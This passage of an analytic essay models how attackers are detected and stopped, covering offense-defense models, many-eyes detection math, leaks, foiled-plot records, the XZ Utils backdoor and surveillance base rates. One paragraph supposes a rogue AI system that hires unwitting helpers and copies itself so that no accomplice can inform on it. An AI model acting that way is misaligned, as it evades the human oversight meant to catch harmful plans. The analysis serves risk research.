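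In the invasion model, a front has a number of points where the attacker might strike. The defender cannot tell which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few. Because defenders fight from cover, the attacker needs some multiple of the defending force to break through at a point (three times, by a military rule of thumb). The number of troops that can usefully fight in one place is also limited.

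Garfinkel and Dafoe plot a case with ten points, where the attacker needs twice the defender's local force and at most one unit of force fits at any point. If each side has one unit, the attacker puts all of it at one point, where the defender has only 0.1 units. That defence stops 0.2 units of the attack, and 0.8 get through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 get through. With four, the number falls back to 0.8, and with five it reaches zero, because the defender then has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit the attacker can fit there.

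Under the same assumptions, suppose the defenders don't know where the attack will come and the attacker's whole force fits at one point. To stop it, they must outnumber it by at least the number of points divided by the required multiple. With ten points and a multiple of two, they need a majority of five to one. With a thousand points, they need 500 to one. A society has far more than a thousand places where someone could attack a crowd, so even an enormous majority may leave few defenders at each one. If the defenders learn the target beforehand, they can concentrate too, and a small force is enough.

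Surprise of this kind worked for the Allies in Normandy in 1944. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe how a long disinformation campaign made the Germans spread their troops over many plausible landing sites. The Allies still suffered several times as many casualties as the Germans in the landings, because attacking from the sea is so difficult. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that with much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have defended each site more comfortably.

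Their software model concerns zero days, which are vulnerabilities that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. If a system contains N vulnerabilities and the two sides find A and D of them at random, the attacker can expect to hold A(N − D)/N zero days. With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. A majority does well in this model at any level of investment. If the defenders find nine and the attacker finds one, the expected number is only 0.1. The model leaves out new vulnerabilities that programmers add, so in practice the defenders would have to find vulnerabilities faster than new ones appear.

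Both models share a few features that are enough to produce OD-scaling. A defender can hold any point it fully covers, and with enough investment it can fully cover every point. Until then, the attacker can find gaps, and success at one point gives it at least some success overall.

Missile defence probably lacks one of these features. An interceptor can miss, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, partly because they would get in each other's way. In the model that Garfinkel and Dafoe use, the expected number of hits is

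Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits. Suppose that P is 0.5, every surviving missile hits, and the defender fires two interceptors at each. Four missiles then produce one hit on average, and forty produce ten, although the ratio has not changed. Growth on both sides favours the attacker without limit. A larger majority still helps, since ten interceptors per missile would reduce the expected hits from forty missiles to about 0.04.

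They think saturation is more plausible against swarms of drones, since defending drones can hover and engage several attackers in turn. They leave terrorism and attacks with pathogens for later work. In attacks on crowds, defenders seem far from covering every point, so growth on both sides would still favour the attacker. However, this extrapolates from very simple models, which include only one round of fighting and no reinforcements.

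### Does the balance ever change much?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology shifts the balance as much as people fear. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by a factor of about a million without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. He also presents a graph of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies a great deal from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though weapons changed from swords to bombers. He concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to be different.

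His tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need to secure their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore causes trouble for the attackers who use it.

*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (Tabarrok, 2024) adds a second mechanism. The more value a new weapon threatens, the more its potential victims can afford to spend on neutralizing it. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than its carriers are worth.

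Critics objected first to the evidence. O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, pointed out that the balance is normally a relation between two sides fighting over something, and that global war deaths do not measure it. A strong defence can even raise deaths by prolonging a war, as in the First World War. Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's post, mentioned castles, which favoured defenders until cannon made them obsolete, and machine guns, which favoured defenders again. Commenters on the LessWrong copy noted that the graph's logarithmic scale makes swings of several orders of magnitude look modest. One of them added that people put valuable things online only because encryption now lets them protect those things. If attackers still had the advantage there, the internet would be smaller but would look just as stable.

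These objections seem strong enough to defeat the claim that the balance rarely changes, at least on the evidence of war deaths. They leave a weaker claim standing, which is that new weapons have usually led to new defences and that predictions of permanent dominance for attackers deserve suspicion. Even that is less comforting than it sounds. As O'Keefe argues, a temporary advantage is enough if the attacker can use it to eliminate the other side, and history contains many societies that stronger neighbours conquered or destroyed. (He also argued that the worst wars have become deadlier over time, but moved away from that point after a commenter questioned whether the data show a trend.)

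Tabarrok's first explanation also fails for the attackers who matter most here. Wei Dai, another commenter, observed that a person who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon is not trying to defend anything. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual consists of such people. Similarly, O'Keefe points out that an AI system that no longer needed people to maintain it could make the air unbreathable without endangering itself.

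A related worry is that the historical record consists mostly of states that wanted to survive their own wars. The writer gwern gave the example of nuclear weapons designed to poison large areas with long-lived radiation. In his view, nobody seriously doubts that such weapons are feasible, and states have not built them because states have no use for them. Their absence from the graph is therefore weak evidence about what someone without a state's motives might do.

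The second explanation, that defenders adjust their spending, could still apply against a suicidal attacker. But adjusting takes time, and the defenders have to do it before the attack or survive the first one. Fin Moorhouse, also commenting on the post, suggested that speeding up both attack and defence favours the attacker if some part of the defence takes a fixed time, such as waiting for a person to decide. He was not sure he accepted the argument, but it fits the shootings, where police who arrive in three minutes can interrupt a ten-minute attack but not a two-minute one.

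## How do more watchers raise the chance of catching an attacker beforehand?

A warning a week before an attack would give the police plenty of time, and whoever gives it doesn't have to be strong, armed or near the target. In Hirshleifer's terms, spotting a plot is a best-shot problem, because only one person has to notice it, even if everyone else misses it.

Suppose that n people each have a chance p of noticing, independently of one another. Any one of them misses the plot with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one notices is therefore

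chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each watcher independently has a 1% chance of noticing the attacker's preparations, the chance that at least one notices is 9.6% with ten watchers, 63% with a hundred, and 99.996% with a thousand. The first few watchers each add nearly a percentage point, but later ones add less because someone else has probably noticed already.

When p is small, the chance of catching the attacker depends almost entirely on n multiplied by p. Reaching 95% takes about 3/p watchers, which is 300 if each has a 1% chance of noticing and three million if each has a one-in-a-million chance. An attacker who becomes ten times harder to notice therefore cancels out a tenfold increase in watchers. The number n includes only people who come across some trace of the plot. In a country of 60 million, that might mean a landlord, a few neighbours and a dozen suppliers.

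### What biologists learned from flocks

In *On the advantages of flocking*, Pulliam (1973) applied this reasoning to birds that look up from feeding to check for predators. A field experiment in *Flocking as an antipredator strategy in doves* (1975) gave his argument some support. Larger flocks of wild doves were more likely to detect an approaching aerial predator, though only within certain limits.

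*Many-eyes and sentinels in selfish and cooperative groups* (Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that includes time. Each animal scans at random moments, at its own average rate. If S is the sum of those rates and a predator takes time τ to approach, the chance that at least one animal sees it is 1 − e^(−Sτ). For a plot, doubling the preparation time raises the chance of detection as much as doubling the number of watchers, as long as the plot stays equally visible throughout.

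The same mathematics lets us add up watchers with different chances of noticing an attacker. A watcher who notices with probability p gets a weight of −ln(1 − p), so one watcher with a 50% chance is worth about 69 watchers with a 1% chance each.

Pilgrim and colleagues modeled why some species spread the watching across the whole group while others, such as meerkats, post a few sentinels. In their model, it depends on how the burden on an animal grows as it watches more. In an open field, an occasional glance barely interrupts feeding, but an animal that watches all the time goes hungry, so every animal watches a little. Where there is a tree or a mound, climbing it takes most of the effort and paying more attention from the top adds little, so one or a few animals do all the watching.

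Some human watching probably requires training, and some doesn't. A neighbour can notice strange deliveries without changing their day. Recognizing a worrying order for laboratory equipment takes training, and someone who has that training may as well watch full-time. A larger population therefore helps mainly with signs that an untrained person would recognize.

### Shared blind spots

The formula holds only if watchers miss things independently, and real watchers often don't. According to *Multiple Sentinels in a Cooperative Breeder Synchronize Rather Than Coordinate Gazing*, animals of many species are more likely to look up when others are already doing so, which increases the time when nobody is watching. Ten animals that each look up a tenth of the time would have at least one head up 65% of the time if they acted independently, but only 10% of the time if they all looked up together.

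A shared blind spot is a kind of attack that all watchers of one type miss for the same reason. For example, every supplier of chemicals might check orders against the same list of dangerous substances, and an attacker might use one that is not on it. Let s be the chance that an attack falls into the blind spot. Then

chance of detection = (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The chance of detecting an attack can never exceed 1 − s. With s = 5% and p = 1%, a thousand watchers detect 94.996% of attacks and a million detect 95%.

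Adding a different type of watcher can raise the maximum chance of catching an attack. If a second group of a thousand also has a 5% blind spot, unrelated to the first group's, the two groups together miss about one attack in 400. The gain is smaller if the blind spots overlap, perhaps because both groups learned what to look for from the same past attacks. A million copies of one AI model may be closer to one type of watcher than to a million types.

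The 5% figure also depends on the attacker not knowing where the blind spot is. An attacker who learns that no supplier checks for a certain substance will choose it, so s is close to 1 for that attacker.

### Why witnesses may stay silent

In the biologists' models, an animal that sees a predator warns the others, but people who notice something suspicious may keep it to themselves, especially if they think someone else will report it. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed this problem as a game and connected it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described in 1968.

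Suppose N people witness the same thing. Each of them gains b if anyone reports it, but whoever reports it pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. The cost might be an hour with the police, the loss of a friend or the risk of looking foolish. Let q be the chance that any given witness stays silent. A witness who reports gets b − c for certain. One who stays silent gets b unless the other N − 1 also stay silent, which is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone follows the same strategy and nobody would gain by changing it, the two choices are worth the same. That gives q^(N−1) = c/b, and so

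chance that nobody reports = q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If reporting costs a tenth of what it gains for each witness, the results are:

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

Adding witnesses makes it more likely that nobody reports, but the chance of this never rises above c/b. If the burden of reporting were only a thousandth of the benefit, even a very large crowd would stay silent at most one time in a thousand. Making reporting less burdensome, for instance by allowing anonymous reports, may therefore help more than adding witnesses.

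The benefit of calling also depends on whether witnesses believe the threat is real. Suppose each witness values stopping a mass murder at 100,000 times the trouble of a phone call. If they are certain about what they saw, c/b is 0.00001 and somebody will almost surely call. If only one in 10,000 similar sightings turns out to be a plot, the expected benefit is smaller and c/b rises to 0.1, as in the table. If it is one in a million, calling is more trouble than it is worth to any of them, so nobody calls. Early signs of a plot tend to be the most ambiguous, although reporting them would leave the most time to act.

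The game has other equilibria, in which one particular witness always reports and the others never do. Diekmann (1993) notes that people usually can't reach these without coordination. A laboratory can coordinate its staff by making one person responsible for passing on concerns. *Let George Do It* also points out that it isn't hard to find large groups that have overcome their free-rider problems.

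Real crowds do better than the game suggests. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated disagreements to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present, and each additional one multiplied the odds of help by 1.10. At that rate, ten more would multiply the odds by about 2.6.

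On average, 3.8 people intervened, less than a quarter of those present. Each person may still have felt less responsible in a larger crowd, though Philpot and colleagues did not test that. If so, the extra people more than made up for it.

The high rate partly reflects a broad definition of help, which included a calming gesture with an open hand, something much easier than stopping a gunman. The footage also came from inner-city areas with many bars and shops, and the link between crowd size and help is a correlation. Its main limitation as evidence about plots is that everyone on the street could see the conflict, whereas a neighbour who smells chemicals through a wall may not know what they are or whether anyone else has noticed. The footage is therefore good evidence that crowds respond to obvious trouble, but much weaker evidence that people report ambiguous signs.

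### Accomplices and leaks

An accomplice knows the plan is real, may know the date and the target, and can often bring evidence. Accomplices may be much more reluctant to inform than a neighbour would be, because they risk prison or revenge and presumably joined because they wanted the attack to succeed. But people change their minds, quarrel, boast and make mistakes. Each recruit therefore gives the attacker more labour but also adds a watcher who sees far more than any outsider.

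Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how secrets leak as more people share them. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. In his model, each of N conspirators has a small chance p per year of giving the secret away, deliberately or by accident. Any leak is enough to expose the conspiracy, and outsiders never discover it on their own. After t years,

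chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

For a small plot, this is almost the same as 1 − e^(−pNt), the formula for the flock with accomplices in place of birds.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out:

| Secret | People (upper estimate) | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
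| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. With the lowest of the three values, at most about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% risk of exposure, or about 1,250 people for ten years.

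By those numbers, accomplices seem to add almost no risk of exposure to a small plot. If five people prepare an attack for a year, the chance of exposure is 0.002% at the lowest value of p and about 0.12% at the highest. For a 50% chance, the leak rate would have to be about 14% per person per year, more than 500 times Grimes's highest estimate. The rate could plausibly be that high when the secret is a planned mass murder, but three scandals inside large institutions aren't enough to establish that, and the record of foiled plots is better evidence.

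The paper also contained a mathematical error. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that the equations failed when the number of conspirators changed over time. As conspirators died, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out could fall, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this by adding up the changing risk over the whole period. The results for a constant number of conspirators stayed the same.

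The yearly formula also caps expected leaks at one per year, so even a million conspirators would have a 37% chance of keeping their secret for a year. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used weekly steps instead. In the original paper, a secret shared by 714,000 drug-company employees took 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. In the later one, a secret shared by 886,640 took 45 weeks, mostly because of the shorter steps rather than the additional staff. The choice of step hardly affects the result for a plot with five members.

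### What the critics leave standing

The more serious objections concern p. In the discussion that led to the correction, another commenter argued that nobody could get a general value from three cases when one estimate was more than 50 times the other two. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that Grimes used only secrets that came out, since nobody can count the ones that didn't. That may make p too high. But Grimes also counted whole workforces, when far fewer people can have known the secrets, which makes p too low. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the estimate from that case would be a hundred times higher. Grimes acknowledges both problems and says he chose large headcounts to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

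Hagen also discusses two points from Dentith's *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*. Dentith argues that many participants in a conspiracy may not know what they are part of, so they have little to reveal, and that the people who exposed Grimes's three cases were not conspirators themselves. Hagen replies that those people did at least work for the institutions concerned. This suggests that the watchers of a plot include colleagues and relatives who learn something about it without having joined.

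Even a genuine leak may achieve nothing. Hagen describes how Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Two of the agency's employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced proof in 2013. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. Likewise, a plotter's nervous friend may call the police and fail to convince them. In estimates of the chance of interdiction, p should therefore be the chance of a report that someone believes and acts on.

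Hagen also argues, crediting the philosopher David Coady, that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. An attacker can accept exposure the day after the attack. A three-month plot may therefore stay secret long enough even if it would certainly be exposed within ten years.

None of this refutes the idea that a secret is more likely to be exposed the more people know it and the longer they have to keep it. Grimes himself thinks that secrets survive mainly because few people know them, not because those people are unusually discreet. Attackers can also make exposure less likely by telling few people.

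### Attackers who need no accomplices

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plotter has four accomplices, each with a 20% chance of informing, and that a thousand outsiders each have a one-in-10,000 chance of noticing something and reporting it. The chance of detection is 59% from the accomplices alone, 9.5% from the outsiders alone, and 63% from both together. If the plotter can manage without the accomplices, the chance falls to 9.5%, and it would take nearly 9,000 more outsiders to bring it back to 63%.

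Lone attackers sometimes give themselves away by confiding in a friend or bragging. Working alone may also take longer, which gives outsiders more time to catch them, and some attacks are too difficult for one person. Still, single attackers carried out nearly all the attacks in ALERRT's count, possibly because groups are easier to catch, although lone attackers may just be more common.

An AI model that provides missing expertise could let someone attempt alone an attack that used to take a team. The model would then replace a recruit who might have gone to the police. The company that runs the model might notice the attacker's preparations instead, as Barak hopes, but not if the attacker has downloaded the model.

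A rogue AI system might not need a human accomplice. If it hired people to receive parcels or operate equipment without their knowing the purpose, they would be closer to curious neighbours than to accomplices. The system could also copy itself to do the work a human plotter would give to recruits. If the copies shared its goals, there would be little risk of any of them informing on it.

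## Who has stopped attacks, and at what stage?

Researchers have studied several hundred terrorist plots that never reached their targets, along with shootings that nobody prevented. Their work helps show who notices an attacker beforehand and what those people do about it. It is less useful for estimating how often they stop the attack, because many plots are never recorded.

### Where the first clue comes from

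In *Building on Clues*, Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2010) used open sources to study what kinds of information led, or could have led, to the discovery of 86 terrorist plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009. Some of the plots were foiled and others were carried out. The American Prospect quotes their finding that observations by police or the general public led to the discovery of more than 80% of the foiled plots.

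That share may be too high. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the intelligence agencies' contribution, because they used open sources and looked mainly at domestic cases. The figure also combines police officers with everyone else, so it doesn't show how many plots an untrained watcher would have caught.

The United States has more than 17,000 state and local police agencies. If the 86 plots had been spread evenly among them, each would have encountered one about every 2,200 years. Hardly any officer can learn from experience what a plot looks like, so the police depend more on people close to the plotters. Strom and colleagues concluded that racial, ethnic or religious profiling damages trust with people in or near radical movements. In the volunteer's dilemma, this loss of trust would make reporting a greater burden for the witnesses who know most.

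*30 Terrorist Plots Foiled*, written by Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill (2010) for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counts at least 30 foiled plots against the United States since September 2001 and credits law enforcement with preventing all but two. This is compatible with *Building on Clues*, since the police usually make the arrest even when somebody else supplies the clue. But Carafano and colleagues were defending counterterrorism powers that they thought were being challenged, which gave them a reason to count generously.

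In the two exceptions, in 2001 and 2009, passengers and flight attendants overpowered a man with a bomb on an airliner. *When “Top Secret America” Could Not Connect the Dots* (Breslow, 2013) lists the 2001 attacker, Richard Reid, among the largest homeland security failures since 9/11 because he evaded the authorities until he was in the air. The same event therefore appears as a success in one list and a failure in another, since the authorities did not catch Reid beforehand but defenders sitting a few feet from him in the cabin stopped him.

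Dahl (2011) argues in *The Plots that Failed* that most foiled plots collapse because the authorities obtain very precise information about a specific plot by a specific group, not because a brilliant analyst pieces together scraps that mean nothing separately. This information usually comes from ground-level domestic work rather than foreign espionage. The finding fits the earlier calculation, in which one watcher with a good view was worth dozens with a poor one. Members of the public may still matter a great deal if their vague tips lead the police to look for something more precise.

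Dahl later examined 230 thwarted attacks in *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security* (2021) and found that domestic plots had greatly outnumbered those of foreign terrorist organizations since 9/11. This may partly explain why local watchers do so well, since a plotter who lives in the country has neighbours, relatives and colleagues there.

Schneier's *Why Some Terrorist Attacks Succeed and Others Fail* summarizes a Homeland Security Institute study of eight plots against airliners and passenger trains. The factors that most determined success or failure came before the attack, and one of them was the plotters' own carelessness about secrecy. The institute still considered controls at airports and stations critical, but thought they worked best when combined with ways to detect a plot during planning. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often attacks are stopped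 at each stage.

### What people noticed before American shootings

In *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) looked instead at attackers whom nobody had stopped. They started with 160 active shootings that the FBI had recorded between 2000 and 2013 and kept the 63 for which police files had enough information about the shooter's earlier life, leaving out shootings that seemed spontaneous. Two researchers coded each file independently and settled their disagreements with a third.

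In every case, at least one person had noticed something that worried them. The shooters showed an average of 4.7 kinds of worrying behaviour, such as signs of mental distress, trouble with other people or confused thinking. Thirty-five of them (56%) had told someone that they intended to hurt people.

| Who noticed worrying behaviour | Share of shooters |
|---|---|
| Classmates (student shooters only) | 92% |
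| Spouse or partner (shooters in a relationship only) | 87% |
| Teachers or school staff (student shooters only) | 75% |
| Family | 68% |
| Friends | 51% |
| Co-workers | 40% |
| Others, such as neighbours | 37% |
| Police | 25% |
| People online | 10% |

A handful of people close to the shooter therefore did most of the noticing. Each shooter had worried several people, so a single case could involve more than one response. In 83% of cases someone spoke to the shooter directly, and in 54% someone did nothing. Someone told the police in 41% of cases, and another authority in 51%. Silver and colleagues suggest that loyalty, disbelief and fear of the consequences hold people back. The people best placed to notice an attacker may also find it hardest to report them.

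The police received reports about 26 of the 63 shooters, and all 26 attacked anyway. But a report may have been about a quarrel or a strange remark, and the person may not have committed a crime yet. Silver and colleagues warn that many of these signs would not have suggested deadly violence to a reasonable person at the time.

The time available was often short. Silver and colleagues could determine the length of planning for only 34 shooters, of whom 26 had planned for at least a week. Because planning can happen entirely in someone's head, they separately measured the time spent obtaining the means, such as guns and ammunition. That took a week or longer in 46% of the cases where they could establish it. About a third of the shooters already owned a gun. Nearly three-quarters had a connection to the place they attacked, often a school or workplace, which may be why only 14% are known to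 have approached or watched their target beforehand.

Since all 63 shooters carried out their attacks, the sample probably understates how often would-be shooters reveal their intent. If half of those who revealed it had been caught, and none of those who kept quiet, the sample would be missing another 35 people who revealed their intent. Including them would raise the share who did so from 56% to 71%. The sample also leaves out people who behaved in similar ways but never shot anyone, and they must be far more numerous.

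### Europe in 2025

Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) puts foiled plots and completed attacks side by side. Ten EU member states reported 45 attacks in 2025:

| Type of terrorism | Completed | Failed | Foiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jihadist | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Right-wing | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Left-wing and anarchist | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Other or not specified | 1 | 2 | 1 |
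| **Total** | **22** | **3** | **20** |

Overall, 44% of attacks were foiled, but the share differed greatly between ideologies. From 2023 to 2025, the authorities foiled 42 of 62 jihadist attacks (68%) but only one of 65 left-wing and anarchist attacks. Left-wing attackers mainly damaged buildings and vehicles, and Europol reports no victims. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the authorities concentrate on plots that might kill people. If so, the chance of foiling a plot depends partly on how hard the police look for it, as well as on how visible it is.

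The method also seems to matter. Excluding the 12 left-wing attacks, attackers completed 11 of the remaining 33. Europol's breakdown of weapons implies that nine of those 11 were stabbings, one was a shooting and one involved a vehicle. Attackers therefore completed nine of the 15 stabbings but only two of the other 18 attacks, which included planned bombings.

We would expect this if longer preparation gives watchers more to notice. In September 2025, two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives for an attack on a prominent public figure, and their internet searches for instructions led to their detection. An attacker who takes a knife from the kitchen doesn't need to search for instructions. Europol likewise expects simple attacks to remain especially hard to identify and disrupt because they need little planning. The numbers are small, though, and some of the difference may come from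 how police classify cases, since a half-built bomb is much easier to recognize as a foiled attack than a knife in a drawer.

Countries classify foiled attacks differently. France reported eight foiled jihadist attacks and Austria six, while Germany reported none, although German police arrested a man in April 2025 on suspicion of preparing a serious act of violence. Across the EU, police arrested 53 people on suspicion of preparing jihadist attacks. Some of those arrested probably belonged to the same plots, but some states may also decide that a plan was too vague to count as an attack.

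### The XZ Utils backdoor

Terrorists usually try to keep outsiders away from their preparations. In the XZ Utils case of 2024, the attacker did much of the work in public.

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on it for more than two years, won its maintainer's trust and gained the authority to publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let whoever held the right key run commands on affected servers. About five weeks later, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning. By then the backdoor had reached test editions of several Linux systems, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

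Reading the code did not expose this backdoor, although supporters of open-source software often argue that flaws come to light because so many people can read the code. The attacker had disguised part of the backdoor as test data and put the script that activated it only in the packaged releases, so anyone who read only the public repository, where reviewers normally look, would have missed the script. Freund caught the backdoor because he was measuring speed rather than reviewing code, and the attacker had mistakenly slowed down logins.

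We can't tell from a single discovery how lucky it was. If an average of three users of the test editions would independently have found the backdoor before its wide release, the chance that at least one would find it was about 95%. If the average were 0.1, the chance would be about 10%. In either case, a success would appear to be the work of one engineer who happened to look, because the first warning ends the search for everyone else.

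Good watching makes a discovery like this more likely, so the discovery is slight evidence in favour of having many watchers. We could conclude more from it if we knew how many similar backdoors remain undiscovered. Having more people test unfinished software also raises the chance that someone finds a backdoor by accident, provided they are free to investigate and have somewhere to publish a warning. But none of these many people noticed anything decisive in the two years Jia Tan spent gaining trust.

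### Plots missing from the counts, and plots that should not be there

Some successes never become public. A Belfer Center policy brief points out that intelligence successes receive less publicity than failures, and that several widely used terrorism databases leave out foiled attacks. Anyone who relied on those databases would greatly underestimate how often plots are stopped. More recent projects try to correct this. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* describes one that compares failed, foiled and completed attacks from 1993 to 2017, with 121 plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries.

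Other counts may include plots that would never have hurt anyone. Dahl reports that organizations that study American terrorism prosecutions have argued that the government exaggerates how many plots it has foiled. In some cases an informant or undercover officer advanced the plot, for instance by encouraging the suspects or offering them weapons. Some of those suspects would probably have done nothing if left alone, while others might have found a real accomplice, and it is very hard to tell afterwards which would have happened.

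Europol's three-year figures for jihadist attacks, 42 foiled and 20 completed, suggest a 68% chance of interdiction. If half of the foiled plots would have come to nothing anyway, the police prevented 21 of 41 real attacks, and the estimate falls to 51%.

Court results don't resolve this. European courts issued 406 convictions and 99 acquittals for terrorist offences in 2025, but many of the cases concerned propaganda, financing or membership of a banned group. Even a conviction for preparing an attack doesn't show that the attack would have happened.

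No count includes people who begin to prepare an attack and then give up unnoticed. Suppose there were 40 such abandoned plots in addition to the 62 jihadist attacks Europol counted. The authorities would then have detected 42 of 102 plots, or 41%, so watchers would be worse at noticing preparation than the record suggests. But the abandoned plots harmed nobody, and the number of completed attacks would still be 20. Some of these people may have given up because they feared that a friend or supplier would report them, in which case the watchers prevented attacks they never knew about.

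### How much each phase contributed

Despite these problems, the record gives fairly good evidence that ordinary attacks are more likely to be prevented during preparation than defeated after they start. Europol lists 42 foiled jihadist attacks between 2023 and 2025 and no failed ones. Even if nine in ten of the foiled plots would never have become attacks, that would leave about four real attacks prevented. The chance of interdiction would then be only about 17%, so the ranking of the two phases is much more certain than any estimate of d.

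The comparison somewhat understates what resistance achieves, because "completed" doesn't mean that the attackers did all they wanted. The nine completed jihadist attacks of 2025 killed five people and injured 81. Police, bystanders and doctors may have prevented many more deaths, as they do in active shootings, where people at the scene sometimes overpower the gunman. Europol's totals don't include harm prevented during an attack.

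Interdiction may also make successful attacks less deadly, an effect the totals don't show. If people who try to build bombs tend to get caught, the attackers who succeed will mostly be those who chose knives. Europol offers a different but compatible explanation, that attackers may use simple methods because they lack experience or a network to provide resources and guidance.

These records are a much less certain guide to catastrophic attacks. The attacks in them were mostly simple, and the 22 completed in the EU in 2025 killed six people in total. A team making a pathogen would probably need more time, equipment and knowledge than someone planning a stabbing, which should give watchers a better chance of catching it. But its members might not give themselves away, as Jia Tan's two years of patient work show. Stabbings and shootings also provide almost no evidence about how well a society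 would resist a weapon that keeps spreading after its release.

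## Why do searches of whole populations find so few attackers?

Most of the foiled plots described so far were discovered because someone noticed a particular person. The authorities can also use bulk surveillance to look for attackers whom nobody has reported, by collecting data on a whole population and searching it for signs of an attack. Almost everyone in the population is innocent, so even a very accurate search will flag far more innocent people than attackers.

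### One test on a hundred million people

Suppose 100 people in a country of 100 million are preparing an attack. The base rate, or the share of attackers in the population, is then one in a million. The authorities have a test that flags 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people.

The test catches 99 of the 100 attackers. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,900 people, or about 100,000 false positives. A flagged person therefore has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of being an attacker, although the test is right about 99.9% of the population.

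The general rule is

odds after the test = odds before the test × (share of attackers flagged ÷ share of innocents flagged)

Here the ratio in brackets is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is an attacker by that much, but the odds start at one to a million, so they rise only to about one to a thousand.

Catching the hundredth attacker would hardly change this result, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would avoid flagging 90,000 innocent people. In a search of everyone, the false-positive rate therefore matters much more than whether the test catches 95% or 99% of attackers.

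The authorities then have to find the 99 attackers among the 100,000 other people flagged. If each flag takes ten hours to investigate, investigating them all takes about a million hours, or a year's work for some 600 people. Suppose those 600 take the files in random order, and one of the attackers will strike in a month. They will get through about a twelfth of the files by then, so the chance of interdiction is about 8%, even though the test almost never misses an attacker.

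It would also be hard to find out whether a test was this good. Measuring the false-positive rate is fairly easy, because anyone can run the test on a million ordinary people and assume that nearly everyone it flags is innocent. The share of attackers it catches is harder to measure, because there are few known attackers to test it on. A test that flagged all 20 past attackers it was tried on might still miss about one in seven future ones, since a test that catches 86% of attackers has about a 5% chance of flagging 20 in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Future attackers may also behave differently, especially if they know what the test looks for.

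### When a second test helps

A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the people whom the first one flagged, changes the picture completely if the two tests are independent:

| Stage | Attackers remaining | Innocent people remaining | Chance that a remaining person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After one test | 99 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
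| After two independent tests | 98 | about 100 | about 1 in 2 |

At ten hours each, investigating these 198 people would take about 2,000 hours, which is little more than a year's work for one person.

Two tests are independent if an innocent person who fails the first is no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the second. Real tests often aren't independent. If one test looks for purchases of fertilizer and another for reading about fertilizer, farmers will fail both. Suppose a tenth of the innocent people who fail the first test also fail the second. The authorities are left with 10,000 innocent people instead of 100, and each remaining person has about a 1% chance of being an attacker. If half of those who fail the first test fail the second, 50,000 innocent people remain, and if the second test repeats the first on the same data, all 100,000 do.

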